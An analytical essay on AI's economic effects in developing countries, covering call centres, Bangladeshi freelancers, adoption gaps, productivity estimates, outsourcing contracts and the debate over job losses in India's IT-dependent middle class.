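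For the new service, Klarna recruited students, professionals and entrepreneurs who could log in from home, in what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber-type of setup". He hoped they would eventually replace the outsourced agents. An outsourcing firm could therefore lose its easy work to the chatbot and its harder work to Klarna's own remote staff.

By November 2025, Siemiatkowski was saying that the chatbot did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). That number of agents was 22 percent higher than at the start of the year. But Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026), a filing with the American financial regulator, shows that active customers grew by 28 percent in the year to December. The chatbot may have had more customers to serve without taking over a larger share of the work.

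The filing also shows that customer service and operations cost $51 million in the last quarter of 2025, up from $46 million a year earlier. The cost per active customer fell from 50 cents to 43 cents. That fits Klarna's description of a "dual-track" service, in which AI takes routine questions and people take the rest. But the filing doesn't separate the chatbot's contribution from other savings. It also gives no figure for outsourced agents, so it doesn't show whether Siemiatkowski's remote staff have replaced them.

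Chatbots could make it harder for countries such as Kenya or Egypt to build larger call-centre industries, because new suppliers often start with the simple queries that chatbots take first. But an AI assistant like the one in the Philippine study could help inexperienced staff compete with agents in Manila sooner. The assistant in that study also improved the written English of agents outside the United States. Such help would matter much less if clients had few entry-level jobs left to send abroad.

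### Freelancers after ChatGPT

Freelancers felt the effects of AI earlier. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) summarises two studies of them. In the first, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) studied job posts on a leading freelancing platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding work that AI could easily do had fallen by 21 percent relative to posts for more manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after AI image generators appeared. In the second, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that freelancers in the most affected occupations lost jobs and earnings.

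These early results come from a time when AI made more mistakes and many clients were still experimenting with it. Some clients may have returned to freelancers after a disappointing trial, while others may have started using AI only once it improved. Betai and Chen's data, which run to the end of 2024, show a larger fall, of 34 percent, in contracts for developing countries. But they counted contracts instead of job posts and compared skills differently, so the two figures don't show that the decline accelerated. Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found that demand also moved between skills, which left some freelancers better off.

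These figures don't show what freelancers think is happening or why they use AI. Hasan, a Syracuse University researcher who had worked as a platform freelancer for three years, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in Bangla between May and August 2025. He found them through personal contacts, referrals and Facebook groups. All had completed at least three paid projects and earned more than $300. They mostly worked in design, software, marketing or writing. Twenty-five were students, and 18 helped support their families.

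Of the 30 freelancers, 21 used generative AI in their work and 16 said it was replacing freelance work. Users were more likely to say this (13 of 21) than non-users (three of nine), but with so few people, the difference could easily be chance.

Eleven of the 16 freelancers expected the losses to fall mainly on others, such as beginners, people who did basic tasks or people in another field. One web developer, for example, thought that AI was very bad for graphic designers and content writers but that web work was still in demand. These freelancers saw learning to use AI as a way to stay among the people it would help.

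### Why freelancers use a tool that may lower their pay

Hasan calls online freelancers' situation an "adoption bind". Each freelancer has good reason to use AI, but when competitors and clients use it too, the price of the work falls. Suppose a designer charges $20 for a logo that takes her four hours. AI would let her make it in one hour, but if every other designer also uses AI, competition pushes the price down to $5. If she refuses to use AI, she earns that $5 for four hours of work.

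| Who uses AI | Price of a logo | Hours she spends on it | Her hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $20 | 4 | $5 |
| Only she does | $20 | 1 | $20 |
| Everyone except her | $5 | 4 | $1.25 |
| Everyone | $5 | 1 | $5 |

The designer earns more by using AI whether or not the others do. But once everyone uses it, her hourly pay falls back to $5, and she needs four times as many orders to fill the same working week. If clients respond to the lower price by buying twice as many logos, designers as a group have half as many hours of work and earn half as much.

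Some of the freelancers described falling prices. Sajjad Hossain, a student who had moved from graphic design to academic writing, said freelancers he knew used to have an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but people now did it for $1 to $3. He mainly blamed inexperienced freelancers who undercut everyone else, and to a lesser extent design templates and AI. Prices on a crowded platform might therefore have fallen even without ChatGPT.

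Clients can also push prices down without using AI. Israt Jahan, who does search engine optimisation and social media marketing, said that when she asked a client why they had offered less, the client replied, "I can do this with AI, too." She had no easy way to prove the client wrong. An exposure index can measure whether AI can do a task, but not how much a freelancer's pay falls because a client believes it can.

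The interviews are better evidence of how the bind works than of how common it is. Only three of the 30 freelancers directly described pressure on prices, and none thought their own use of AI had lowered what they earned. Hasan found many of the freelancers through his own networks, and nobody else checked how he classified their answers. He suggests using platform records to test the idea, by tracking the price of the same task over time and the share of jobs that go to new accounts.

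The share going to new accounts matters because freelancing is useful to students partly for the experience. Faisal Chowdhury, a web developer, told Hasan that clients now often build 60 to 70 percent of a software project with AI and then get stuck. Finishing it takes a fairly senior developer. Beginners used to be able to learn on the part that clients now build with AI.

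## Do developing countries share in the gains from AI?

Developing countries are gaining less from AI than rich ones so far, mainly because fewer of their people and companies use it. Wider use would raise their output, but some of the income could still go abroad. For example, a Brazilian accounting firm that replaces a bookkeeper with a foreign AI agent produces more per worker, but part of its revenue now goes to the agent's foreign provider.

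### The gap in use

In April 2025, nearly a quarter of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, according to the World Bank. In low-income countries only 0.7 percent did. Middle-income countries were in between, at 4.7 percent for the poorer group and 5.8 percent for the richer one. Internet users in high-income countries were about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries, although exposure to AI is only about three times as high.

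These figures probably exaggerate the difference. The World Bank counted internet addresses, so someone who used ChatGPT on both a laptop and a phone could be counted twice, and people in rich countries are more likely to own both. The count also misses most Chinese users, who use other chatbots.

Microsoft's figures cover several AI tools and everyone of working age. Microsoft (2026) reports that 27.5 percent of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4 percent in the "Global South". IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) puts the second-quarter shares at 28.8 and 16.2 percent. The gap widened from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, although use grew slightly faster in the South in proportional terms.

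Some of the gap reflects the kinds of jobs people have. Murugan and colleagues found that a country whose exposure score is 0.10 higher tends to use Anthropic's Claude 12 times as much per working-age person. By Microsoft's measure, the share of people who use AI in such a country tends to be 19 percentage points higher. India and the United States differ in exposure by about 0.10. But countries with more office jobs are also richer, so these comparisons can't show how much of the difference comes from jobs and how much from wealth.

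### What companies do with AI

An AI agent that processes orders can change how a company works more than a chatbot that saves a few minutes on drafting an email. In 2026 the World Bank surveyed more than 4,200 firms in the United States and six developing countries: India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand.

| Firms that use AI | United States | Six developing countries |
|---|---|---|
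| Chatbots, all firms | 34% | 20% |
| Agents or automated workflows, all firms | 24% | 10% |
| Agents or automated workflows, 5 to 19 workers | 14% | 8% |
| Agents or automated workflows, 20 or more workers | 42% | 14% |

Most of the difference in advanced use between the six countries and the United States comes from larger firms. Small firms there are not far behind small American ones, and overall adoption in Kenya and Nigeria is similar to the American rate. Even among Nigerian firms that keep their records mainly by hand, 21 percent use some form of AI, usually a chatbot on a phone.

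The survey covers only registered firms with at least five workers. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 percent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. Most of these workers are outside the survey, and they probably use AI less than workers in the firms it covers.

Managers in the six countries expect AI to raise output per worker by an average of 11 percent over three years, while American managers expect 7 percent. Both groups also expect to employ slightly more people. These are forecasts, and a manager can't easily foresee whether competitors will use the same tools to take customers away.

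### How savings on tasks add up

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, offers a simple way to turn savings on individual tasks into a gain for the whole economy. The paper, which first appeared in 2024, uses a result called Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on it in the United States over ten years.

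| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of the economy | about 20% |
| Share of those tasks that companies will find worth automating within ten years | 23% |
| Tasks affected (20% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Saving on labour in each affected task | 27% |
| Saving on the task's total cost, since labour is just over half of it | about 14.4% |
| Productivity gain (4.6% × 14.4%) | 0.66% |

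The 27 percent is the average of two early experiments, one on writing and one on customer support. The 23 percent comes from research on AI that interprets images, because nobody had a comparable figure for text. The estimated gain depends heavily on this second figure. It would be about 1.4 percent if companies found it worth using AI for half of the exposed tasks, and nearly 2.9 percent if they used it for all of them.

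Other economists have used the same formula with different inputs. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), for example, counts a wider range of occupations. The formula covers only savings on existing work, so it leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which have often mattered more with earlier technologies.

### Why 0.66 percent now looks too low

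A survey of 750 American finance chiefs, cited by the World Bank, implies that AI raised labour productivity in finance and high-skill services by 0.8 percentage points in 2025. A study of 12,000 European firms found that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4 percent on average between 2019 and 2024. If the adopters produced a quarter of Europe's output, the whole economy would gain about 1 percent.

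Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the Philippine call-centre study, compared American productivity with a forecast from January 2020. In 2026, output per hour outside farming was 2.2 percent higher than forecast, and the World Bank attributes the difference to AI. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent would raise output per worker by only a little over 1 percent, even after companies had invested in more equipment to match. If the World Bank is right, the United States has already gained about twice as much from AI as Acemoglu expected in ten years.

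A forecast made just before the pandemic can't separate the effect of AI from other changes since, such as remote work. But even if AI accounts for only half of the 2.2 percent, the gain Acemoglu expected over a decade has already occurred. His inputs also predate agents that can carry out a whole task, so both the share of tasks affected and the saving on each are probably higher now.

### Why poorer countries gain less

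The World Bank extended Acemoglu's method to 52 countries and found that the expected gain from AI in advanced economies was more than double the gain in emerging and developing ones. Lower adoption in poorer countries accounts for about two-thirds of the difference, and lower exposure accounts for one-third.

Invented numbers show how such a split works. In both countries below, AI cuts the cost of an affected task by 15 percent.

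| | Tasks exposed | Share of those for which companies use AI | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 26% | 34% | 1.33% |
| Poorer country | 20% | 20% | 0.60% |
| Poorer country with the rich country's adoption | 20% | 34% | 1.02% |
| Poorer country with the rich country's exposure | 26% | 20% | 0.78% |

Matching the rich country's adoption adds 0.42 percentage points, compared with 0.18 percentage points from matching its exposure. This is encouraging for governments, since companies can start using AI much faster than millions of farm workers can move into office jobs.

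But the split between exposure and adoption may make adoption look easier to change than it is. A country with few accountants and programmers has fewer people with a reason to use AI, so low exposure is one cause of low adoption. Adoption also brings losses. The World Bank thinks slow adoption explains why job adverts for work that AI can replace have fallen less in poorer countries.

The World Bank also estimates how AI could affect potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain. In advanced economies, potential growth in the 2020s could rise from 1.2 percent a year to between 1.3 and 3.6 percent. In emerging and developing economies, it could rise from 4.1 percent to 4.9 percent at most. Because most of the decade has passed, growth is more likely to reach the higher rates at some point than to average them over the 2020s.

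AI could make every country richer but slow the rate at which poorer countries catch up. In the most optimistic scenario, poorer countries would still grow faster than rich ones, but the gap in growth rates would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. They would then need about 56 years, instead of 25, to double their output relative to that of rich countries.

### Could use catch up by 2035?

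The World Bank's baseline scenario assumes that AI will spread much as the internet did, reaching 95 percent of people in high-income countries and 75 percent in low- and middle-income ones by 2055. Use in the poorer countries would grow more than tenfold by 2035, but the gap with rich countries would widen from 24 to 46 percentage points, because more people in rich countries already use AI and their number is growing quickly.

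In a faster scenario, both groups reach 95 percent by 2055, and use in the poorer countries grows nearly twentyfold by 2035. The World Bank considers the baseline more likely.

Both scenarios start from estimates of ChatGPT use in 2025, which is a poor guide to overall AI use. Microsoft's figure for AI use in the Global South in 2026 was 16.2 percent, and a tenfold rise from there would exceed the entire population. The two groups of countries aren't identical, but the difference suggests that AI use in developing countries is already higher than the scenarios assume. The gap in Microsoft's data is also only about half as large as the one the World Bank starts from.

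### Expertise where there is none

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, said when the report came out that "AI has thrown developing economies a lifeline, and they should seize it". He was thinking mainly of places where experts are so scarce that much work requiring expertise never gets done, rather than of call centres.

In Manila, an AI system that answers customers' calls competes with people who already do that job. In a rural clinic without a radiologist, an AI system that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis displaces nobody, and it may find cases the clinic would have missed. The shortage of radiologists is worst in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. Farmers also lack expert help, because governments employ too few agricultural advisers to visit them all. A farmer with a phone could ask an AI system about a diseased crop or when to plant.

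Small businesses could benefit in the same way. A shop with three workers can't hire an accountant, a translator and a marketing manager, but a chatbot can do some of the work of each. A Nigerian start-up that can't find enough good programmers can use AI to build a first version of its product with a smaller team. AI can also help owners borrow money. In Kenya, the mobile-payments service M-PESA has used AI to assess the credit of people without bank accounts from their payments and phone use, aiming to reach 18 million of them.

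A country can share in the gains from AI without building its own version of ChatGPT. The World Bank recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools that do a particular job and suit local languages and conditions.

Acemoglu's formula would miss much of the benefit, because it counts only savings on work that people already pay for. If nobody was reading a clinic's X-rays, using AI to read them saves the clinic no money, but patients may recover sooner and return to work. The hopeful case could therefore be right even if the measured productivity gain is small.

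Evidence that such tools improve people's lives is thin so far. The World Bank found that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Basic services are also missing in many places. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access. In health care, a correct diagnosis does little good if the clinic has no medicine. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists weak data, skills and management as obstacles.

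### A business mentor in Kenya

In a trial in Kenya, Otis and colleagues gave small business owners access to an AI mentor that answered questions about running a business. According to the World Bank, businesses that had been doing well before the trial improved, while those that had been struggling did worse than they would have without the mentor.

The difference seems to come from how owners used the advice. Successful owners asked follow-up questions until they got suggestions that fitted their business, while struggling owners were more likely to act on generic advice even when it was wrong for them.

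The same advice can help one shop and hurt another. For example, two shops might sell an item for $10. The stronger shop buys it for $7 and makes $3 on each sale, while the weaker one buys it for $9 and makes $1. If a chatbot advises both to cut the price by 50 cents, the stronger shop must sell 20 percent more items to earn as much as before, and the weaker shop must sell twice as many.

By contrast, the weakest workers gained most in the Philippine call-centre study. The AI assistant was trained on the work of the best agents in the same job, and agents could see within minutes whether a suggestion had worked. A Kenyan shopkeeper had no such examples to follow and might have waited weeks to find out whether the advice was good. AI can therefore supply scarce expertise more easily for narrow tasks with quick feedback, such as reading an X-ray or identifying a crop disease, than for running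 a business.

The trial used AI that is now more than two years old. A current system can ask about a shop's costs before recommending a price cut, which might prevent some of the harm. Training may help too. In Czechia, a programme that combined training, peer learning and exposure to AI tools raised adoption by 26 percent and helped firms grow. An international study of start-ups in accelerator programmes found that telling founders how other firms used AI raised adoption by 44 percent and almost doubled revenue. But these start-ups are not typical businesses, and their founders probably resemble the successful Kenyan owners more than the struggling ones.

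Research from China also suggests that stronger firms benefit most. AI raised productivity more at large firms and at firms that were already productive.

### Who gains from a cheaper contract?

In exported office work, much of the gain may go to the foreign client. The American insurer from the earlier example used to pay an Indian supplier $3 million a year for a team of 50 engineers. With AI, 30 engineers can do the same work. The table shows each party's gain or loss under two of the contracts described earlier, assuming the AI tools come from abroad.

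| Change in yearly income | Fixed price, 25 percent lower | Cost saving split equally |
|---|---|---|
| American insurer | +$750,000 | +$190,000 |
| Foreign AI company | +$100,000 | +$100,000 |
| Indian supplier, for offices, sales and profit | −$370,000 | +$190,000 |
| Indian engineers | −$480,000 | −$480,000 |
| **India as a whole** | **−$850,000** | **−$290,000** |

India earns less from the project under either contract, even though each remaining engineer produces far more. Indian suppliers could make up the loss by selling about 40 percent more projects of this size if every client paid the lower fixed price, or about 11 percent more if suppliers and clients split the saving equally. India's loss would also be smaller if the 20 engineers who left the project earned money elsewhere.

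The Philippines could fare worse, because if its call centres kept any savings as profit, much of that profit would go to their foreign owners.

### When local companies buy foreign AI

Most office workers in developing countries serve local customers, so their employers' purchases of AI also matter. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which both exporters and local service firms can replace workers with AI agents from abroad.

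Suppose a São Paulo accounting firm pays local staff $100 for bookkeeping that an AI agent could do. Running the agent costs its foreign supplier $10, so the two companies have a saving of $90 to divide. If they split it equally, the firm pays the supplier $55. That $55 goes abroad, and Brazil keeps $45 as profit for the firm or lower prices for its clients. Brazil gains overall only if the bookkeepers find other work that produces more than $55.

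In the model, the supplier's bargaining share is the fraction of the saving it keeps, which is 0.5 in this example. Levy Yeyati used Brazil's national accounts to estimate how large that share can be before using more foreign agents reduces the country's value added at constant prices (what it produces minus what it pays for the agents). The threshold is about 0.15 for local services and 0.66 for exporters, even if the agents cost almost nothing to run.

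When agents cost this little to run, the supplier's share of the saving equals the agent's price as a share of the worker's cost. Brazil would therefore gain from a local service firm's use of agents only if the firm paid less than about 15 percent of what its staff cost. For an exporter, the limit would be about 66 percent, because lower costs let it sell more abroad and earn the foreign currency that Brazil needs to pay for the agents.

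If the Brazilian thresholds applied to India and voice AI cost half as much as a call-centre worker, India's value added would rise when an exporter used the AI and fall when a local bank did. But more of the money spent on the AI would stay in the country if an Indian company supplied it.

The thresholds apply when wages have reached a floor and some workers are already without paid work, so the bookkeepers don't simply move to other jobs. Levy Yeyati had no data on how suppliers and buyers divide the saving, so these results come from a model and don't measure Brazil's losses. In the model, people can also consume more while the country earns less, if AI makes local services cheap enough. A lower export price makes that harder, which is a concern for India, where clients of some IT firms are asking for price cuts of 25 to 30 percent.

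Competition among AI companies would help buyers by pushing prices down towards running costs. AI models that anyone can download and run would also help, but the World Bank reports that their share of notable new releases has declined steadily since 2020. Buyers may also lose bargaining power over time. If Brazilian firms stopped training bookkeepers, returning to human staff would become more expensive, and the foreign AI supplier could charge more at renewal.

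### Workers, owners and the countries that make AI

Gains that stay in a country may still go mostly to owners rather than workers. Minniti and colleagues studied regions of the European Union, where workers receive an average of 52 percent of income. According to the World Bank, they found that workers' share fell by 0.6 to 1.6 percent for every doubling of a region's AI innovation.

A fall of that size would lower a 52 percent share by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. The World Bank gives a smaller range, 0.20 to 0.53 points, presumably because it assumes that innovation less than doubles. High- and medium-skill workers lost the most, mainly through lower wages.

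The effect is small, and it comes from regions that develop AI rather than regions that only buy it. In Bengaluru or Manila, part of the income from AI goes to foreign companies and is not counted in the local split between workers and owners. Both groups could earn less while their shares of local income stayed the same.

Companies that make AI are concentrated in a few countries, as are the most profitable parts of the industry, such as chip design. But some developing countries earn a good deal from making parts and equipment. Goods needed for AI, including chips and electronics, grew from about 13 percent of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17 percent by the end of 2025. Low- and middle-income countries supplied about a third of these exports by value, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand.

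India is one of the ten countries that attract the most foreign investment in data centres, though it is not among those five leaders. Economists disagree about how many lasting jobs data centres create. India may have better prospects in software that adapts existing AI to local needs. Of about 3,600 AI start-ups that the World Bank examined in developing countries, 72 percent were building products for other businesses, and fewer than 1 percent were trying to advance the technology itself.

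### More trade, but whose exports?

Economists at the World Trade Organization (WTO) expect AI to increase trade far more than output. In the most optimistic scenario in *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers and Kalachyhin, 2025), AI adds 13 percent to world output (about 0.8 percent a year) and 35 percent to the volume of trade (about 2 percent a year) over 15 years. The WTO's own range for the increase in trade, which the World Bank cites, is 34 to 37 percent by 2040.

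AI can increase trade by translating languages, speeding up customs checks and helping small firms find foreign buyers. A Vietnamese accountant who speaks little English could use AI to work for clients in Australia. Bekkers and Kalachyhin conclude that poorer countries would gain more if they improved their digital infrastructure and used AI more widely.

But the trade forecast doesn't show which countries would earn more. When the São Paulo accounting firm pays a foreign AI company $55, trade in services rises by $55 even if Brazil's income falls. If the Indian supplier cuts its price by a quarter, the value of India's exports falls although the client gets the same amount of work.

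Kruse and Yu's study of jobs that depend on exports suggests that AI will mostly reinforce countries' existing strengths. Export jobs in rich countries are more exposed to AI, so the World Bank expects larger productivity gains there. Ethiopia and Vietnam, which specialise in farming or manufacturing, would see only small effects. Egypt, Ghana and Indonesia have more export-linked jobs in which AI would help workers rather than replace them, and employment there could rise if exports grow. These results depend on the jobs countries have now, which could change. Egypt is trying to become a regional centre for exported office work, and the more it succeeds, the more its workers will do tasks that AI can take over.

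## Could the loss of office jobs hollow out the middle class?

India's tech industry employs about 1 percent of the country's workers, so even heavy job losses there would not by themselves empty the middle of India's income distribution. They could still do great harm to Bengaluru and Hyderabad, where IT salaries support many other jobs, and to graduates, who have few other well-paid options.

### The argument and the people who make it

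Pessimists expect AI to reduce foreign clients' need for Indian programmers and call-centre agents. Little else in India pays graduates as well, so people who lose these jobs, or never get one, would earn less. They would put off buying a flat, spend less in shops and let their cooks go. Eventually, fewer households would have a middle-class income.

The best-known pessimist is Saurabh Mukherjea, who founded the investment firm Marcellus and wrote the book *Breakpoint* with his colleagues Nandita Rajhansa and Sapana Bhavsar. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, *India’s Middle Class Hits a Breaking Point* (Vaishnav, Mukherjea and Rajhansa, 2026), he said the middle class was at its most vulnerable since 1991. Besides AI, he blames a shortage of white-collar jobs that began before AI arrived, social media that tempted people to live beyond their means, and phone apps that made it easy to borrow.

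The brokerage firm Bernstein made a similar argument in an open letter to Prime Minister Narendra Modi in April 2026. It warned that AI could automate the work of the 10 to 15 million people in IT services, BPO and global capability centres, according to Moneylife's *Bernstein Writes Open Letter to PM Modi* (2026). That estimate is about twice Nasscom's count of workers in the whole tech industry.

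Bernstein sells research to investors, and Mukherjea manages investors' money and is promoting a book. His article with Rajhansa, *Lesson for India from the West* (ThePrint, 2026), includes a section on investment implications and bases its account of rich countries on "a literature survey (using AI)". Mukherjea also profits from some of the automation he warns about. Marcellus invested in a company where about 100 operators use AI to watch 30,000 cash machines, which he says would otherwise need 60,000 guards. None of this makes the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the numbers.

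### Did India lose 1.5 million IT jobs a year?

According to an interview in Outlook India, until 2020 IT services firms hired all of the roughly 1.5 million "decent engineers" who graduated each year, and these jobs have since "declined to almost zero". In the podcast, Mukherjea instead says that the industry added a million jobs a year, and sometimes 1.5 million, until about 2015.

Neither version fits an industry of about six million people. At 1.5 million new jobs a year, it would have added 15 million in the decade to 2020, two and a half times its current workforce. Even in the boom year to March 2022, it added only 445,000.

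The claim is also wrong if it refers to new recruits. Graduate hiring has fallen by about half, from a peak of 380,000 a year to 180,000. A less reliable article, *AI Is Dismantling India’s Middle Class*, puts all hiring by IT firms at about 230,000 a year over five years and 170,000 in the year to March 2026. Including moves between IT firms would give a larger total, but it could not have dropped to almost zero, because more than a tenth of staff still leave each year and firms replace many of them.

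The real fall, about 200,000 fewer places a year for graduates, is serious. But India produces about eight million graduates a year, so even at its peak the industry hired fewer than one in twenty of them. In the podcast, Rajhansa cites a report from Azim Premji University that found 40 percent of graduates under 25 unemployed. Most of that unemployment must have causes other than this fall in hiring.

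Mukherjea's figures for white-collar work as a whole come from the job site Naukri. According to Dalal's critical review, *Middle-class India's crisis over Modi, merit, jobs and AI* (2026), *Breakpoint* reports that openings have grown by 3 percent a year since 2020, down from 11 percent in the previous decade. In Business Today's *India's middle class in the crosshairs as white-collar jobs slow down* (2026), Mukherjea describes a similar slowdown, from 11 percent to 1 percent, but in jobs rather than openings.

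A workforce can keep growing while openings are flat, as long as more people join than leave. Flat openings make it harder for a growing number of graduates to find work, but they don't show that white-collar employment has stopped growing. The Business Today article also says in one sentence that Indian tech jobs are shrinking by 1 percent a year and in the next that they are shrinking by 10 to 12 percent, while Nasscom's count rose by about 2 percent.

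NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) gives a more careful warning. In its worst case, employment in tech services falls by 20 to 25 percent, from between 7.5 and 8 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031. NITI Aayog must be counting more kinds of work than Nasscom, since its worst case for 2031 is about what Nasscom counts today.

### Is middle-class pay already falling?

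Mukherjea and Rajhansa define the middle class as the about 40 million taxpayers who earn between 500,000 and 10 million rupees a year, or roughly $6,000 to $120,000. They set the upper limit this high so that the group would account for about half of the country's income. Rajhansa says tax data show that the group's pay rose by only 0.4 percent a year over a decade, before adjusting for inflation. According to the Outlook India interview, real pay fell by about 5 percent a year.

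A fall that steep would cut real pay by 40 percent in ten years. But the method can produce a fall even when everyone gets a raise. Suppose three people earn 480,000, 600,000 and 800,000 rupees. Only the last two are above the 500,000 line for the middle class, and their average is 700,000. If all three get a 10 percent raise, the first person joins the group and the average drops to about 689,000. If Mukherjea and Rajhansa averaged the pay of whoever was in the band each year, as their description suggests, inflation alone would keep bringing in people at the bottom and hold the average down.

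Their other evidence is better. They divided the wage bills of India's 50 largest listed companies by the number of employees and found that average real pay rose from 2007 to 2016 and fell from 2016 to 2025. Hiring more juniors would also lower that average, but no fixed band distorts it. The fall began years before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it.

Starting salaries in IT have also stagnated. ThePrint reports that they rose from 350,000 rupees in 2015 to 380,000 in 2024, a 9 percent increase that was less than inflation. At that pay, a new programmer isn't yet middle class by Mukherjea's definition. A graduate who can't get an entry-level job therefore loses the chance to join the middle class, and the damage may take years to appear in figures on people already in it.

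### Where else could graduates work?

Bernstein doubts that factories or farms could replace the lost jobs. Manufacturing has stayed at 16 to 17 percent of Indian GDP despite government subsidies, according to Outlook Business' *Jobs, AI, Subsidies*. Farming employs 42 to 45 percent of workers but produces only 15 to 16 percent of GDP, so the average worker outside farming produces about four times as much as the average farm worker.

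Recent job growth in India gives some support to this view. *India's Jobs in Transition*, a study from Ashoka University's ICPP, reports that the country added almost 104 million jobs between 2018 and 2025, but that more than 40 million workers entered agriculture. It also found that education raises pay by less than it used to. A country can therefore add many jobs but few that graduates would want.

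Jobs at capability centres are the closest substitute for jobs at IT services firms. The centres employed more than 1.9 million professionals in the year to March 2024, according to telecomlive's *Economic Survey*. But they look for experienced people, and AI can do some of the centres' work too.

Other employers need different skills. The Week's *From IT to construction* (2026) describes hiring as moving towards manufacturing, logistics, health care and renewable energy, and notes that many young Indians look down on blue-collar and field jobs. India's Ministry of Finance lists nurses, carers for old people, physiotherapists and advanced electricians among the skilled workers the country will need. These jobs are harder for AI, but a software tester can't become a physiotherapist without years of training. The ministry also gives no figures on how many such jobs there will be or what they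 will pay.

Mukherjea says India has about 150,000 chip designers and needs around 500,000. He says a designer with five years' experience can earn up to 10 million rupees a year. Filling the shortage would create about 350,000 well-paid jobs, fewer than the tech industry added in its best recent year.

He is also more hopeful than his book's title suggests. The Outlook India interview cites an estimate from the book that India will gain 100 million white-collar gig jobs in ten years, which would be two and a half times the number of taxpayers he counts as middle class. But gig work is the least convincing of the proposed replacements for office jobs, because freelancers elsewhere in South Asia have had less work since ChatGPT came out, and gig work doesn't provide the steady income that makes a household middle class.

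### What an IT salary pays for

When an American bank pays a programmer in Bengaluru, she spends part of her salary on rent, meals, taxis and perhaps a cook. This spending supports other local jobs, and the number that each job supports is called its local multiplier. The multiplier matters most for exported work, which brings in money from outside the city. If a barber closes, customers go to another one nearby, but if the American bank ends its contract, Bengaluru loses that income.

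There are two rough estimates of how many other jobs middle-class work supports in India. An opinion article, The News' *Is AI killing India's IT future*, says that Bengaluru's IT industry employed a million people directly and three million indirectly, or three other jobs for each IT job. It doesn't explain how these figures were calculated. Mukherjea puts the figure at five for each middle-class taxpayer. He and his colleagues assumed that about 200 million of the 350 million Indians who work outside farming without a salary depend on the 40 million taxpayers for their living. The 200 million is partly a guess based on their own experience, and it includes bus conductors, who would still have other passengers if programmers stopped taking the bus.

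If AI eliminated 50,000 of Bengaluru's million IT jobs, the number of other jobs lost would depend on how many each IT job supports and on what happens to the people who held those IT jobs.

| Assumption | Other jobs lost |
|---|---|
| Each IT job supports five others, and its holder finds no new work | 250,000 |
| Each IT job supports three others, and its holder finds no new work | 150,000 |
| Each IT job supports three others, and its holder finds work at half the pay | 75,000 |
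| Only entry-level jobs go, and each supports one other | 50,000 |

The last row uses a smaller multiplier because new graduates have less to spend. If a programmer earning 380,000 rupees spends 60 percent of it locally, and all of that spending becomes wages, it pays for one worker earning about 230,000 rupees. Under the same assumptions, an experienced engineer earning 1.2 million rupees pays for three. AI has so far affected many entry-level jobs, so the knock-on losses may be smaller than an average multiplier suggests. They would grow if layoffs continued among mid-career workers.

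In NITI Aayog's worst case, India would lose 1.5 to 2 million tech jobs. If three other jobs disappeared with each of them, the total would be 6 to 8 million, or 1.0 to 1.3 percent of the country's workers. That would be a modest loss for India as a whole, though a few cities would suffer a severe slump.

Debt could make the fall in spending steeper. Close to half of Indian families have personal loans, and repayments take nearly 40 percent of their annual income, according to Dalal's summary of *Breakpoint*. A family that earns 100,000 rupees a month and pays 40,000 to lenders has 60,000 left to spend. If its income falls by 30 percent and its repayments stay the same, it has 30,000 left, half as much as before.

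The Outlook India interview reports that unsold homes are building up in Hyderabad and Bengaluru, and that some people have borrowed because they expect to be laid off. The unsold homes could also mean that developers built too many. The interview also includes a forecast that higher oil prices will push up interest rates, which would hurt home sales whatever happens to IT jobs.

Jobs could disappear even while export income keeps coming in. In South Asia's business process outsourcing industry, exports surged while firms rapidly adopted AI and younger workers with upper-middling skills lost jobs, according to Ohnsorge's World Bank slides, *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2026). In that case, more of the income would go to owners and senior staff, who probably save a larger share of it and employ fewer cooks and drivers per rupee than young programmers would.

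### Did earlier technology thin out the middle?

Economists usually call this hollowing out "job polarisation". Research on rich countries traced it to computers and robots, which are good at routine tasks that follow explicit rules. Many such tasks were in middle-paid jobs, such as bookkeeping and running factory machines. Cleaners, carers and managers kept their jobs because machines couldn't cope with unpredictable homes and people or exercise a manager's judgement.

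Rajhansa says the same has happened in India in three waves. Machines replaced factory workers, software replaced clerks and secretaries, and AI is now replacing programmers and other people whose work isn't routine. Her example of factory automation is a furniture maker near Pune with sales of a billion rupees a year and three employees. For evidence beyond anecdotes, she relies on Sarkar (2019), *Employment Change in Occupations in Urban India*.

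Sarkar used national surveys of urban workers from 1983–84 to 2011–12. Employment shifted towards better-paid jobs in the 1980s, but in the 1990s and 2000s both low- and high-skill jobs grew while middle-skill jobs declined. Occupations with many routine tasks also lost share. This is evidence of polarisation in a developing country, but the data end more than a decade before ChatGPT. Rajhansa says the data run to 2016–17, which is about when Sarkar released an early version of the paper.

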